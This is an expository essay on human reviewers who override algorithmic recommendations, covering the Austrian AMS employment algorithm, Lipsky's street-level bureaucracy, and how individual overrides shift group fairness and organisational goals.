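# Human Review of Algorithmic Recommendations: Fairness in the Single Case and the Organisation's Goals

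## The people and the system involved in a reviewed decision

In human review of algorithmic recommendations, software assesses a case, and then an employee, the reviewer, makes or confirms the decision. Public employment services, lenders, recruiters, insurers and child welfare agencies have built systems of this kind. A recommendation is the software's output for one case, which can be a score, a label or a proposed action. An override is a decision by the reviewer that differs from the recommendation. The organisation means the people who choose the algorithm and set its goals, including managers, agency heads and sometimes legislators.

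Organisations ask a reviewer to practise individual justice and to serve organisational goals. Individual justice means deciding a case on that person's circumstances, including those that no rule or model accounts for. Organisational goals are aims that someone can measure only over many cases, such as an unemployment rate, a total cost or the share of training places that goes to women. Some of these goals concern group fairness, which is a required relation between the outcomes of groups, such as equal approval rates for men and women. A caseworker who approves one woman's course has neither achieved nor violated equal approval rates, because the rates depend on everybody's decisions and no single caseworker calculates them.

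### One case from registration to outcome

Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, follow a reviewed decision stage by stage, using an employment service as their example. They complain that much of the research never specifies what the "human in the loop" is supposed to do, so they separate two roles. The strategic decision-maker is the organisation, which chooses the algorithm to serve a long-term aim such as lower unemployment. Reviewers act as the practical decision-maker. They know the labour market but not the technology, and there are many of them, each responsible for a region, for example.

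In an invented case, a woman of 47 has lost her job in a shop and registers with the agency. Everything that is true of her that day makes up her state ($S_t$). The agency records a small part of it as features ($X_t$): age band, gender, schooling, care duties, and time in work over the past few years. The rest is hidden ($H_t$), including anything the law bars the agency from recording. It might include that her sister will look after her child from next month, that she has taught herself bookkeeping, and that she is behind with the rent. The form's entry for care duties is just "yes", which leaves out the sister's help.

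The algorithm turns the features into a prediction ($P_t$), for instance a 35% chance that she finds work within three months. A further step combines the prediction with statistics about all job seekers to produce a suggested treatment ($\tilde{T}_t$), which in her case is no funded course. Up to this point the organisation is better informed, because it holds the features, prediction and suggestion for every registrant and can aggregate them in any way. However, it does not have $H_t$.

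The reviewer has the same three items about this woman and also talks with her. The sister and the bookkeeping come up, the reviewer concludes that a certificate would probably get her hired, and the agency pays for a course. This final decision is the applied treatment ($T_t$), and it is an override because it differs from the suggestion. But $H_t$ also contains information that should not affect the decision. A reviewer who refuses a course the algorithm suggested because they dislike a job seeker's accent is also acting on information outside the record, possibly without noticing. The two overrides look alike in the organisation's files unless the reviewer has honestly recorded a reason.

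The outcome is her next state ($S_{t+1}$), which is whether she is in work some months later. It depends on the treatment, her state beforehand, and outside events such as a change in the law on care obligations. The organisation can see thousands of outcomes in its statistics, while the reviewer may never hear of her again. Neither learns what would have happened to her without the course, so a single override is hard to judge even afterwards.

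### The organisation's objective

Tschiatschek and colleagues write down what the organisation wants as a formula. From the algorithms on offer, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$F(\mathcal{A}) = g(\mathcal{A}) + w_1\,\rho_1(\mathcal{A}) + w_2\,\rho_2(\mathcal{A}) + \dots + w_l\,\rho_l(\mathcal{A})$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is a candidate algorithm and $F$ is its total worth to the organisation. The term $g$ is the main objective, such as the number of people who end up in work. Each of the $l$ terms $\rho$ is a statistic about the population under that algorithm; one example in the paper is the change in women's unemployment. The weight $w$ of a statistic is how much the organisation cares about it compared with everything else, and it is negative where a higher value is worse. The total $F$ is the main objective plus the sum of the statistics, each multiplied by its weight.

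The weights an organisation gives its goals can change which algorithm it should choose. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that algorithm A gets 620 of every 1,000 job seekers into work and leaves a gap of 10 percentage points between men's and women's employment, while algorithm B gets 600 into work and leaves a gap of 4 points. If the organisation counts each point of the gap as heavily as 3 people in work, A scores 620 − 30 = 590 and B scores 600 − 12 = 588, so it should choose A. If it counts each point as heavily as 5 people, A scores 570 and B scores 580, so it should choose B.

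Nothing about the job seekers or the software changed between those two results. The weight is a political judgement, and a reviewer who does not know it cannot tell which decisions would help. The formula also has no term for any particular person. The woman with the bookkeeping skills enters only as a tiny part of some very large totals. (The authors allow that a real objective could be a more complicated function of the same statistics. That would not put her back in.)

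The organisation uses $F$ to rate algorithms, but job seekers receive the treatments applied after reviewers have made their changes. Tschiatschek and colleagues argue, using a proof and experiments on a benchmark dataset, that even a limited number of overrides can change the result. They treat this as a variant of the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has different interests and information.

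How far reviewers can change the result depends on their discretion, which is the freedom they have, under the rules and in practice, to choose between decisions. The two can differ, as when a handbook permits any override but a ten-minute appointment leaves no time to find grounds for one. An organisation that wants less discretion can set an override budget, which limits the share of recommendations that reviewers may change (to 5% of cases, for example). Or it can discourage overrides without forbidding them by setting an agreement target, a performance measure that rewards reviewers for staying close to the algorithm's output.

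### The Austrian employment algorithm

The best-known real case of this kind comes from Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS). In 2016 it began work on a system for calculating job seekers' prospects, according to the statement of facts in a judgment of the country's high administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). The system was officially named the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), but most people called it the AMS algorithm. It was attractive because the AMS had so many unemployed people to serve. Unemployment affected almost a million people a year in Austria, and more than 94,000 had gone over a year without lasting work, according to *Jedem Arbeitslosen das Seine?*, a commentary published in the Wiener Zeitung before the planned launch.

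The model was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. It estimated how likely a job seeker was to be in work for a set number of days within a set period. *Better Together?* (2024), a study of how people deliberate about the algorithm, describes a short-term and a long-term score for each job seeker. The features were coarse. The list reproduced in *Information That Matters* (2024) divides age into three bands, education into three levels, and occupations into production and services. For work history, it includes only whether a person had worked at least 75% of the days in the past four years. Care obligations counted only for women. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof recorded that the model left out motivation, capacity for self-help, addiction, debts and housing.

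The system then sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects so that the AMS could direct its spending. The AMS expected people in the high group to find work quickly and planned fewer measures for them. It planned to give most support to the medium group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report. Accounts of the low group differ in emphasis. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) describes them as people whom the AMS expected to need more support and would refer to another facility. The trade publication PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in this group kept access to 90–95% of support measures but lost access to expensive specialised training.

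Gender and nationality lowered the predicted chances of some job seekers. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* reports the argument, made in defence of the algorithm, that this bias would in theory bring them more help, since lower scores meant more support. If the later reports of the funding rules are right, that holds for someone whom the lower score moves from the high group to the medium one. It is doubtful for someone whom it moves from medium to low, because the low group had no access to the most expensive courses. The woman from the shop, with "yes" in the field for care duties, could well be in that position.

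Her counsellor (the AMS's word for the reviewer) would have been able to correct this. Counsellors could replace a score if they gave a reason, and the software could not then overwrite the correction. They had to discuss the person's prospects in an interview and record any disagreement. A counsellor who doubted a result could also ask a designated colleague in the regional office to check whether it was plausible. PPC Land adds that the offices monitored corrections so that managers could step in where counsellors routinely accepted the output, which is roughly the reverse of an agreement target.

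Most of this was never put into practice. The AMS planned to make the system compulsory from 1 January 2021, but on 16 August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited it from that date unless a proper legal basis existed by then. The authority also saw a conflict with Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. It objected that counsellors had the final say only under internal guidelines that did not bind the AMS, and that some decisions might in practice rest on the score alone. The Federal Administrative Court disagreed and lifted the ban in December 2020. It reasoned that counsellors made the final decision, and that whether short appointments would lead them to copy the score was not a question for that case.

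The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled this ruling on 21 December 2023, and the lower court had to reconsider the case. On 1 September 2025 it sided with the AMS again, in the latest known ruling. The EU research agency Eurofound reports in its summary, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), that the decisive point was that counsellors kept full authority over the decision and could override the algorithm. The court allowed no further ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one.

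The ruling establishes little about reviewers' behaviour. The court saw no indications that counsellors would treat the score as decisive, and it pointed to the training, instructions and controls, but those are features of the system's design rather than evidence of what counsellors did. *Better Together?* states that the AMS never used the system live, while PPC Land dates a voluntary pilot from the end of 2018. At most, a pilot could have shown how counsellors used their power to make corrections, and nobody observed compulsory use across the country.

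The AMS no longer has the tool, although Eurofound reads the ruling as support for its continued use. The AMS had to delete everything connected with it in the autumn of 2020 and lost almost all of its investment of around 2.5 million euros. After the ruling, its head, Johannes Kopf, told the press that he would not revive the project, as VOL.AT reported. The data protection authority remains cautious. In a circular to public bodies, it warned that extensive preparation of a decision by an AI system can fall under Article 22 even when a person makes the final decision, and it advised them to document how much influence that person actually has (Datenschutzbehörde, 2026).

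### Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats

Frontline staff had to balance the single case against the caseload as a whole long before agencies had algorithms. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with people directly and have a good deal of discretion. Their agencies ask them to respond to each person as an individual, but give them caseloads they can manage only by processing people en masse. Lipsky argues that more money does not reliably solve this problem, because a better service attracts more demand. The agencies' goals also tend to be vague or contradictory, and managers have few good ways to measure whether a decision was right.

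Staff cope by developing routines. They ration their time, make people wait and sort clients into a few types. They may pick out the clients most likely to succeed, because successes show up in the figures (Lipsky calls this creaming), or lower their expectations of what the job can achieve. Lipsky's central claim is that these routines, though no legislator voted for them, together effectively become the public policy that people experience. For example, if a statute promises every job seeker an individual plan but overloaded counsellors give everyone over fifty the same leaflet, then in practice the policy for people over fifty is to give them that leaflet.

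The formula of Tschiatschek and colleagues starts from an organisation that sets the policy and reviewers whose decisions may depart from it. Lipsky argues instead that frontline staff make policy whatever the organisation intends, and that its stated goals are one influence among several. His account grew out of American public services whose clients mostly had nowhere else to go, so it fits reviewers at a bank less well, because the bank's customers often can go elsewhere. An employment office is close to his original cases. The AMS already sorted people into target groups such as older workers and the long-term unemployed, as the Wiener Zeitung commentary pointed out, and the algorithm's groups would have added to these. A score might have saved counsellors time that they could spend on the interview, but it might also have become their quickest routine for dealing with clients.

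Why do fairness in the single case and the organisation's goals conflict even when everyone involved means well? Which targets, rules and working conditions make the conflict worse? How much of it can a better design resolve, and how much is left for somebody to decide?

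## Why the fair decision in one case can work against the goal

Admission rates depend on all of an office's decisions, so admitting one more woman can narrow or widen the gap between men's and women's rates, and a reviewer cannot tell which from her file. Where places are limited, admitting her also means rejecting someone else.

### A course with 100 places

Suppose an office has 100 places on a course and 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. It wants to admit the same share of each group. Its algorithm scores every applicant out of 100. Group B tends to score lower, so the algorithm recommends everyone in group A who scores at least 60 and everyone in group B who scores at least 50. That produces 50 recommendations for each group.

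A reviewer then interviews some of the applicants and finds eight people in group A who should have a place but whom the algorithm turned down. One has already taught himself half of the material. Another scored badly because she spent two years out of work nursing her father, who has since died. The other six cases are about as good. The reviewer admits all eight and records true reasons, and a supervisor who read the files would probably agree with every decision.

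The course still has only 100 places. The office makes room by withdrawing the eight recommendations with the lowest scores, and all of these belong to people in group B, because only group B had people with scores in the low 50s on the list. Group A ends up with 58 places and group B with 42. The gap between the admission rates is

$$G = \frac{a}{100} - \frac{b}{100}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers admitted from groups A and B, and each group has 100 applicants. Since $a + b$ has to equal 100, a place that moves from B to A adds one point to A's rate and takes one from B's. Eight such moves open a gap of 16 percentage points.

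The reviewer never meets the eight people who lost their places. Nobody found fault with their applications, and the office probably tells them, truthfully, that the course was full. An override budget might not reveal the problem either. A 5% limit allows ten changes to 200 recommendations, and the reviewer made eight. The total exceeds the limit only if the office also counts the eight withdrawals, which bring it to sixteen.

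The overrides may still have helped with the office's other aim, getting people into work. Suppose the course raises the chance of finding a job by 30 percentage points for each person the reviewer admitted and by 20 points for each person who lost a place. On average, the swaps then add 8 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.8 of a job. They are worthwhile only if the organisation values each point of the 16-point gap at less than 0.8 ÷ 16 = 0.05 of a job. An organisation willing to give up 3 jobs among 1,000 job seekers to close the gap by one point (0.6 of a job among 200) values each point at 12 times that limit, so it would reject the swaps.

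The figure of 20 points is also much less reliable than the figure of 30, because the reviewer arrived at 30 by talking to people, while 20 is an estimate for people nobody talked to. If interviews in group B would have turned up equally good reasons, and the true figure for those eight people was 35, the swaps left the office 0.4 of a job worse off and further from both of its goals.

Knowing more about each applicant would not completely solve this. Tschiatschek and colleagues imagine a reviewer who has access to a person's true state and can predict perfectly whether training would lead to work. If the organisation only wants as many people as possible in work, this reviewer can simply apply a cut-off to the predicted chances. But the organisation might also want to encourage certain parts of the population to gain qualifications, and then the simple cut-off may be wrong. Nothing about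 the applicant would tell the reviewer so. (Where different reviewers handle different groups, they would have to coordinate as well.)

### Patients passed over for a donor organ

Staff in the American transplant system face a version of this problem in which the people passed over can be identified. When a deceased donor's organ becomes available, software lists the compatible patients and ranks them under national rules based on factors such as medical urgency, biological match and waiting time. An organ procurement organisation, the regional body that recovers organs from donors, then offers the organ to the patients' transplant centres in that order. A centre can decline on behalf of its patient, and the organ deteriorates while the offers go on. Staff who fear that nobody will accept it in time sometimes skip ahead to a centre they expect to say yes, a practice known as allocation out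 of sequence. Federal regulations leave some room for this by allowing a centre to transplant an organ into any medically suitable patient if the organ would otherwise go unused.

Taken alone, a decision of this kind can be easy to defend, because a kidney that goes to the fortieth patient on the list does more good than one that goes to nobody. Unlike the override in the course example, which helped one person but damaged a total, this one helps increase the total number of organs used, at the expense of whoever was next in line. But the ranking also serves aims that exist only across many patients, such as equal access, and staff undermine those aims if they often depart from it.

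The ranked list shows afterwards whom the staff skipped, but not who lost a transplant as a result. If every centre higher up would have declined, skipping them did their patients no harm and saved an organ. If the third patient's centre would have accepted, that patient lost a transplant. A count of everyone skipped will therefore overstate the number of people harmed, and because the staff did not ask the centres, nobody can say with confidence by how much. The patients who gain are also unlikely to be a random selection, since a hurried coordinator will tend to call centres with a reputation for accepting quickly.

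### One patient or many similar patients

In both examples the conflict comes from scarcity. It might also arise if people apply different standards when they think about one person than when they think about many. In a 1990 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky presented medical problems in two versions, one about an individual patient and the other about a group of comparable patients, and compared the choices of the people who read each version.

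Tversky (1992) summarises the results in *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force office that funded his research. When the physicians had an individual in mind, they were more likely to order an additional test, spend more time on the assessment and recommend a therapy with a high chance of success and some chance of harm. He adds that the discrepancy is a recognised professional norm and that laypeople's judgements show it too.

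Redelmeier and Tversky found that a risky but worthwhile therapy looked less attractive for many patients than for one. This is surprising when compared with how people choose between bets. The economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who would refuse a single bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but would accept a hundred of them. The colleague's preference is partly reasonable, because a hundred bets bring in $5,000 on average and the chance of losing money overall is below one in 2,000. By analogy, the therapy should look more attractive when many patients receive it.

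Later researchers mostly found no difference in the choice of treatment. In the original therapy question, which students answered about a woman with a blood condition, the switch between one patient and many accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers. In an exact replication, it accounted for less than half a per cent, and with better wording of the response options people leaned slightly the other way. In a further experiment, 168 doctors, medical students and undergraduates ranked nine flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine, either for one patient or for 1,000. On a scale where 10 was worst, "no vaccine" had an average rank of about 8.4 for one patient and 8.2 for 1,000, a difference that chance could easily produce. (Most of the undergraduates had the intuition that the number of patients would change how they saw the option of no vaccine. It barely did.)

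One explanation is that people add up gains and losses of money across bets, but don't add up gains and losses across patients. Somebody who loses $100 on one bet and wins $200 on the next is $100 better off. If one patient loses two years of life and another gains ten, nobody is eight years better off, so people may decide what is right for one patient and apply that answer to all of them. Similarly, a woman in group B who lost her place on the course gains nothing from the success of the man who took it, although the office offsets her loss against his gain in its totals.

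This evidence explains little of what reviewers do. The failed replications concern treatments, so they leave open whether people order more tests and spend more time when they think about an individual, which is closer to a caseworker's situation. The patients in the treatment scenarios also weren't competing, since one patient's therapy took nothing from anyone else. A reviewer who applied the same standards to one applicant as to 200 would still have displaced eight people from group B.

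### Individual justice and human judgement

If attention to single cases can work against an organisation's goal, the organisation might wonder why it should keep a reviewer. Reuben Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. He means a demanding version of individual justice, in which the decision-maker assesses each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them.

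*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) explains why a predictive model cannot do this. A model equates a person with a set of recorded features and bases its output on what happened to earlier people with similar features. Everyone with the same features gets the same result. More detailed records make the categories smaller, but the model still scores people as members of a category. Binns traces the objection back to Aristotle, who held that some matters, including human behaviour, cannot be judged correctly in general terms. A reviewer can look at information that the model does not take in and can consider mitigating circumstances. The woman who nursed her father may share every recorded feature, and therefore a score, with someone who was out of work for two years for quite different reasons, but a reviewer can tell them apart.

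Public administration faces a version of this problem. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, contrasts rules, which have fixed definitions and make decisions predictable, with standards, which let staff respond to circumstances. Frontline staff must treat everyone equally by following rules and also use discretion in individual cases. Following Lipsky, Green holds that pursuing either goal necessarily conflicts with the other, and that there is no objective way to set the balance between them.

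The claim that a fair decision in one case necessarily conflicts with an organisation's goals seems too strong if those goals concern groups. The Austrian employment model counted care obligations only for women. A counsellor who corrected the score of a woman with reliable childcare would have treated her more fairly, and if the correction got her onto a course, it would also have reduced women's disadvantage as a group. Whether an override helps or harms the goal depends on which errors the model makes and which of them the reviewer finds.

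The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made the best-known reply to the demand for individual justice in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that judgements that look individual also rest on generalisations, which are just harder to see. The reviewer who admits the self-taught applicant presumably believes, from applicants she has met before, that people who study by themselves tend to finish courses. Without some belief of this kind, the fact that he studied at home would give her no reason to admit him.

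Schauer's reply seems right about how the reviewer reasons in the eight overrides. Each override relies on a small unwritten rule, such as "disregard a gap in employment if the applicant was caring for a relative and no longer has to". Once somebody writes the rule down, the office can apply it to all 200 applicants. Five people in group B might also have left work to care for a parent who has since died. In that case, the decision that was fair to one woman left five others in the same position without a place. Comparing her case with the others would reveal this, but the strict idea of individual justice excludes that comparison.

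A narrower version of Binns's claim still holds. Somebody had to notice that the father's death mattered before anyone could write a rule about it, and no form has a field for everything that might matter. But his argument was about models that accept a limited range of inputs. Software that can read an applicant's own account of their circumstances has fewer such limits, which weakens the claim that only a person can take in an unexpected fact. It is still an open question whether software should have the authority to decide that an unforeseen fact is a good reason.

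*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) starts from the applicants instead. Every rule derived from data will be wrong about some people through no fault of their own, and which people depends on the rule. A single new data point can change the rule completely. Usually nobody can tell in advance who the exceptions are. If decision-makers could, they would correct the rule. The paper concludes that individuals have a right to be an exception.

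An interview partly solves this problem because it supplies facts that the rule did not have. But it can only find exceptions among people who are interviewed and asked the right questions. If the eight people admitted from group A had a right to be considered as exceptions, so did the eight who lost their places, but the office never checked whether those eight were exceptions too.

### Individual fairness and group fairness

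Machine learning researchers use the term "individual fairness" for something less demanding than individual justice. A model is individually fair if people who are similar for the purposes of the task get similar results. This appears to conflict with group fairness whenever a model meets a group target by preferring somebody with a lower score. In the course example, a man in group A with 58 points could reasonably object that he is turned down while a woman in group B with 52 gets a place.

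Binns argues that this conflict is less fundamental than it looks, because somebody has to decide what counts as similar. In his main example, a college admissions panel might find that members of one group face greater adversity, which costs them an average of 100 points on the SAT, a standard American admissions test. The panel could then treat a score of 1,500 from that group as equivalent to 1,600 from the other. This is a measure of individual fairness, since it compares one applicant with another, but it has the same justification as a rule that equalises admission rates. Both assume that the difference in scores reflects unjust circumstances.

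Suppose instead that the panel attributes the difference to free choices, such as one group studying harder. It could then compare raw scores, or use a group measure that accepts the difference, such as equal calibration, which requires a predicted 70% chance of success to mean the same thing in both groups. Binns concludes that the important disagreement is between views of the world. He relates these views to two labels from earlier work by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues. "What you see is what you get" describes people who trust the recorded differences, and "we're all equal" describes people who attribute them to structural bias. Two group measures can also conflict if they are based on different views.

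His second example concerns the discretion of frontline staff at a bank. In the bank's records, women appear to repay loans less reliably than men. One possible reason is that clerks in the past were more lenient with men about deadlines, so they recorded a woman's payment as late but overlooked the same delay by a man. Each act of leniency may have been kind to the customer at the counter, but together they would have created a difference between men and women in the records, which a model trained on them would treat as a difference in reliability.

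For the course, Binns's argument solves half of the problem. Suppose the office has concluded that circumstances beyond their control lower the scores of people in group B by 10 points, and that the two groups' scores otherwise have the same distribution. The woman with 52 points then counts as having 62, and the man with 58 has no complaint unless he disputes the 10 points. But when the office made room for the reviewer's eight admissions, it ignored this adjustment and withdrew the recommendations with the lowest raw scores. If it had used adjusted scores, it would have withdrawn about four recommendations from each group. Group A would have had 50 + 8 − 4 = 54 places and group B 46, a gap of 8 places instead of 16. The rest of the gap came from using raw scores, which the office had already rejected as a measure of similarity.

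The remaining 8-point gap exists because everyone the reviewer admitted belonged to group A. A better measure of similarity between recorded features cannot remove the gap, because the reviewer's reasons were not in the records. Binns says that neither individual nor group fairness measures achieve individual justice. The office could restore the 50–50 split by taking all eight places from other people in group A, but those eight people would still lose out to applicants whom a reviewer happened to interview.

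The ten-point adjustment may be right on average for group B, but it is too much for a member who has had an easy life and too little for one who has had a very hard one. Binns accepts that the assumptions behind such an adjustment are hard to establish and politically contestable, and that people may reasonably question whether the organisation should have the power to make them. A reviewer could correct the adjustment in single cases, but the split would then again depend on whom the reviewer talks to.

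### Relevant facts and prejudice

If good reasons outside the records were equally common in both groups, and the reviewer was equally likely to find them, the chance that all eight would come from group A would be 1 in 256. There are innocent explanations for the pattern. The reviewer may work in a district where most applicants belong to group A, or the model may leave out something that matters more often for that group. The reviewer may also have treated the two groups differently.

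Such a difference need not be deliberate. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that information missing from the record can also influence reviewers through biases they are unaware of. For example, race can still affect the decision after an office removes it from the model, because the reviewer sees and hears the applicant.

In extreme cases, it is easy to tell relevant facts from prejudice. For example, what an applicant has already taught himself affects whether the course will help him, but his accent does not. A reviewer can check for prejudice by asking whether he would accept the same fact as a reason if the applicant came from the other group.

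A case is more difficult when the facts are relevant but the reviewer has not looked for them equally in both groups. Suppose the algorithm turned down 50 people in each group, and 8 of them in each group have an excellent reason for admission. The reviewer finds people from group A easier to talk to, so those conversations move on to family and plans, while applicants from group B get only the standard questions. The reviewer discovers all eight reasons in group A and none in group B. Every reason on file is true and relevant, and the reviewer could sincerely deny any prejudice. But the eight applicants from group B are still rejected, as they would have been if the reviewer had heard their reasons and ignored them.

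Written reasons can expose a reviewer who lacks good ones, but they would not expose this reviewer. To detect the bias, the office would have to compare what the reviewer asked people in each group and how often an interview led to an override. It would also need many cases. In an office with 100 unbiased reviewers who each make eight such overrides, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will favour group A all eight times by luck, even though the chance for any given reviewer is only 1 in 256.

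## How individual overrides add up to a different policy

Tschiatschek and colleagues draw two conclusions, Observation 1 and Observation 2, about how much control an organisation keeps once reviewers can change its algorithm's recommendations.

### Two limits on the organisation's control

Observation 1 is that when reviewers may change any recommendation, the organisation has no control over which goals the decisions serve, because reviewers can replace the recommendations with any policy they like. The organisation can still have a lot of influence. If caseworkers accept 95% of recommendations, the choice of algorithm shapes most decisions, but only while caseworkers keep accepting them.

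By Observation 2, an organisation that ignores its reviewers can pick the wrong algorithm even if those reviewers are allowed to change at most a share $\epsilon$ of the recommendations. The proof constructs such a case with two algorithms and no group statistics. The organisation wants to train everyone who would not find work otherwise, so it rates each algorithm by how accurately it identifies those people.

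Suppose algorithm A1 classifies 810 of 1,000 job seekers correctly and algorithm A2 classifies 800 correctly. The organisation tests both on old records and buys A1. Its reviewers may change 5% of the recommendations, or 50 cases. A2 tends to make mistakes about people whose forms omit something simple, such as a relative who has started looking after the children, and a short interview can supply the missing fact. A1 tends to make mistakes because of later events, such as a factory closing in the spring, which no interview can reveal. The reviewers would have corrected 50 of A2's mistakes, raising its total to 850, but they find nothing to correct with A1, so the organisation stays at 810.

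The proof works whenever A1's lead is smaller than the share of cases that reviewers may change. Here the lead is 1 point, and reviewers may change 5% of cases. If reviewers can also replace correct recommendations with wrong ones, any lead below 10 points could disappear, because A1 could lose 5 points while A2 gains 5.

This result is an odd warning about reviewers, because every override in it is an improvement. The organisation's mistake was testing the software without the people who would use it. The proof also shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are.

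### Choosing an algorithm without knowing the reviewers

Before a launch, an organisation rarely knows what its reviewers will do with an algorithm. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that it could prepare for the worst by using a max-min rule:

$$\mathcal{A}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{A}} \; \min_{\pi \in \Pi(\mathcal{A})} F(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is a treatment policy, which describes who gets which treatment after the reviewers make their changes. $\Pi(\mathcal{A})$ is the set of all policies that reviewers could produce with algorithm $\mathcal{A}$. For each algorithm, the organisation finds the policy in this set that gives the lowest value of its objective $F$. It then picks the algorithm for which this lowest value is highest.

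The rule would not have prevented the mistake in the proof. In the worst case, reviewers use their 50 changes to spoil correct recommendations, which leaves A1 with 760 correct cases and A2 with 750, so the rule also picks A1. It protects against the harm overrides can do but doesn't account for the errors they can correct.

The rule does make a difference if reviewers can lower the score more with one algorithm than with the other. Suppose reviewers may change only the cases that the software marks as uncertain, and each bad change lowers the score by one point. Algorithm C scores 590 by itself and marks 60 cases, while algorithm D scores 585 and marks 20. At worst, C ends up with 530 and D with 565, so the organisation should pick D, even though C scores higher without review.

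Few offices employ people who would use every permitted change to do damage, so the max-min rule is probably too pessimistic for most of them. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) makes the milder assumption that a decision-maker follows the recommendations to some extent and otherwise continues with existing practice. An organisation can then choose the recommendations that work best at that level of adherence. In the paper's simulations, ignoring partial adherence sometimes made performance much worse. However, an organisation can estimate the level of adherence only once staff have begun to use the system.

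The organisation does know beforehand how its reviewers decided without an algorithm, and it can use that knowledge. In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) look for recommendations that cannot make group fairness worse than it was, whichever ones the reviewers follow. They mainly measure fairness by equality of opportunity, which for a lender requires that men and women who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one.

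Suppose, with invented figures, that loan officers working alone approve 60% of the men who would repay and 50% of the women who would repay. The bank introduces an algorithm that recommends approval for 70% of each group, so the algorithm is fair by itself. If the officers follow it for men but decide as before for women, the approval rates become 70% and 50%, and the gap doubles from 10 points to 20.

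An algorithm that recommends approval for 55% of both groups carries no such risk. Men end up with a rate of 60% or 55%, depending on whether the officers follow it, and women with 50% or 55%. No combination produces a gap larger than the original 10 points. Ge and colleagues prove that an algorithm is safe in this sense only if it meets three conditions:

- Its own gap between the groups is no larger than the reviewers' gap was.
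- For every type of case, it is at least as favourable to the worse-off group as the reviewers were.
- For every type of case, it is no more favourable to the better-off group than the reviewers were.

The last condition has a drawback. The algorithm with 70% for both groups would have given more loans to people who would repay them, and no woman lost a loan even when officers followed it selectively. The safe algorithm can only lower the approval rate of deserving men. People who would rather help one group than nobody will find this hard to accept, although someone competing with the newly approved men for housing might not.

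If reviewers already treat the groups equally, the only safe algorithm repeats their own decisions and is therefore useless. Ge and colleagues also show that there may be no algorithm that is safe, fair by itself and at least as accurate as the reviewers. They conclude that an organisation concerned with final decisions might do better with an algorithm that is unfair by itself.

They tested this in a simulation based on criminal sentencing in Virginia, where a state commission introduced a risk score in 2002 to help judges identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. They used 15,106 earlier decisions to estimate how each judge decided without a score. They used another 7,327 decisions from 2003 and 2004 to estimate when judges followed the score and to compare other tools the state might have introduced.

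A tool built only for accuracy made outcomes for Black and white defendants less equal for 54% of the 170 judges. A tool that was fair by itself improved equality and accuracy on average, but it reduced equality for 14% of judges and accuracy for 27%. With the safe tool, equality fell for only two judges, by a negligible amount that the authors attribute to estimation error. The judges whose decisions became least equal under the other tools were more likely to follow a recommendation more lenient than their own judgement if the defendant was white.

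These percentages depend on the assumption that judges would have followed a different tool in the same pattern as the real one. The guarantee for the safe tool doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does require a good estimate of how judges decide alone. Under the paper's bound, if that estimate is off by up to 3 percentage points, the gap could grow by as much as 12 points, which would be more than the original gap for the loan officers.

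### How far a few overrides can move a small group

An override budget that looks strict across the whole caseload can still let reviewers change a large share of the recommendations for a small group, because it does not limit how many of the overrides fall on that group.

Suppose there are $N$ cases and reviewers may change a share $\epsilon$ of them, so they can make $\epsilon N$ changes. A group makes up a share $s$ of the cases and has $sN$ members. If every change falls on this group and goes in the same direction, the group's approval rate moves by

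$$\frac{\epsilon N}{sN} = \frac{\epsilon}{s}$$

For example, if reviewers may change 2% of 1,000 cases, they have 20 changes. A group with a 10% share has 100 members, so its approval rate can move by 20 percentage points. A group that makes up half of all cases could move by only 4 points, and one that makes up 5% could move by 40. (The rate also has to stay between 0 and 100%, so a group with an approval rate of 90% can gain at most 10 points.)

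The limit is tighter if the number of places is fixed and the budget counts withdrawals as well as admissions. Each admission then uses up two changes. With 20 changes, reviewers can make 10 swaps, which raise the small group's rate by 10 points and lower everyone else's by 1.1. In general, the gap between the group and everybody else can move by

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2s(1-s)}$$

This comes to about 11 points here. The earlier course had 100 places and 200 applicants, so $s$ is one half and the 16 changes make $\epsilon$ 8%. The formula gives the same 16-point gap for that course.

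If reviewers spread 20 changes over 1,000 cases without regard to group, only about two would fall on the small group, so a shift as large as 20 points needs a common cause. That could be one office that handles most of the group's cases, or a belief that many reviewers share. Suppose 20 caseworkers have all heard that people without a driving licence drop out of the course, and hardly anyone in the small group has a licence. Each makes a single override, turning down one member of the group for this reason. Every file contains a plausible explanation and the office stays within its 2% budget, but the group's approval rate falls by 20 points. This is how Lipsky thought frontline routines become policy, except that here each caseworker uses the routine only once.

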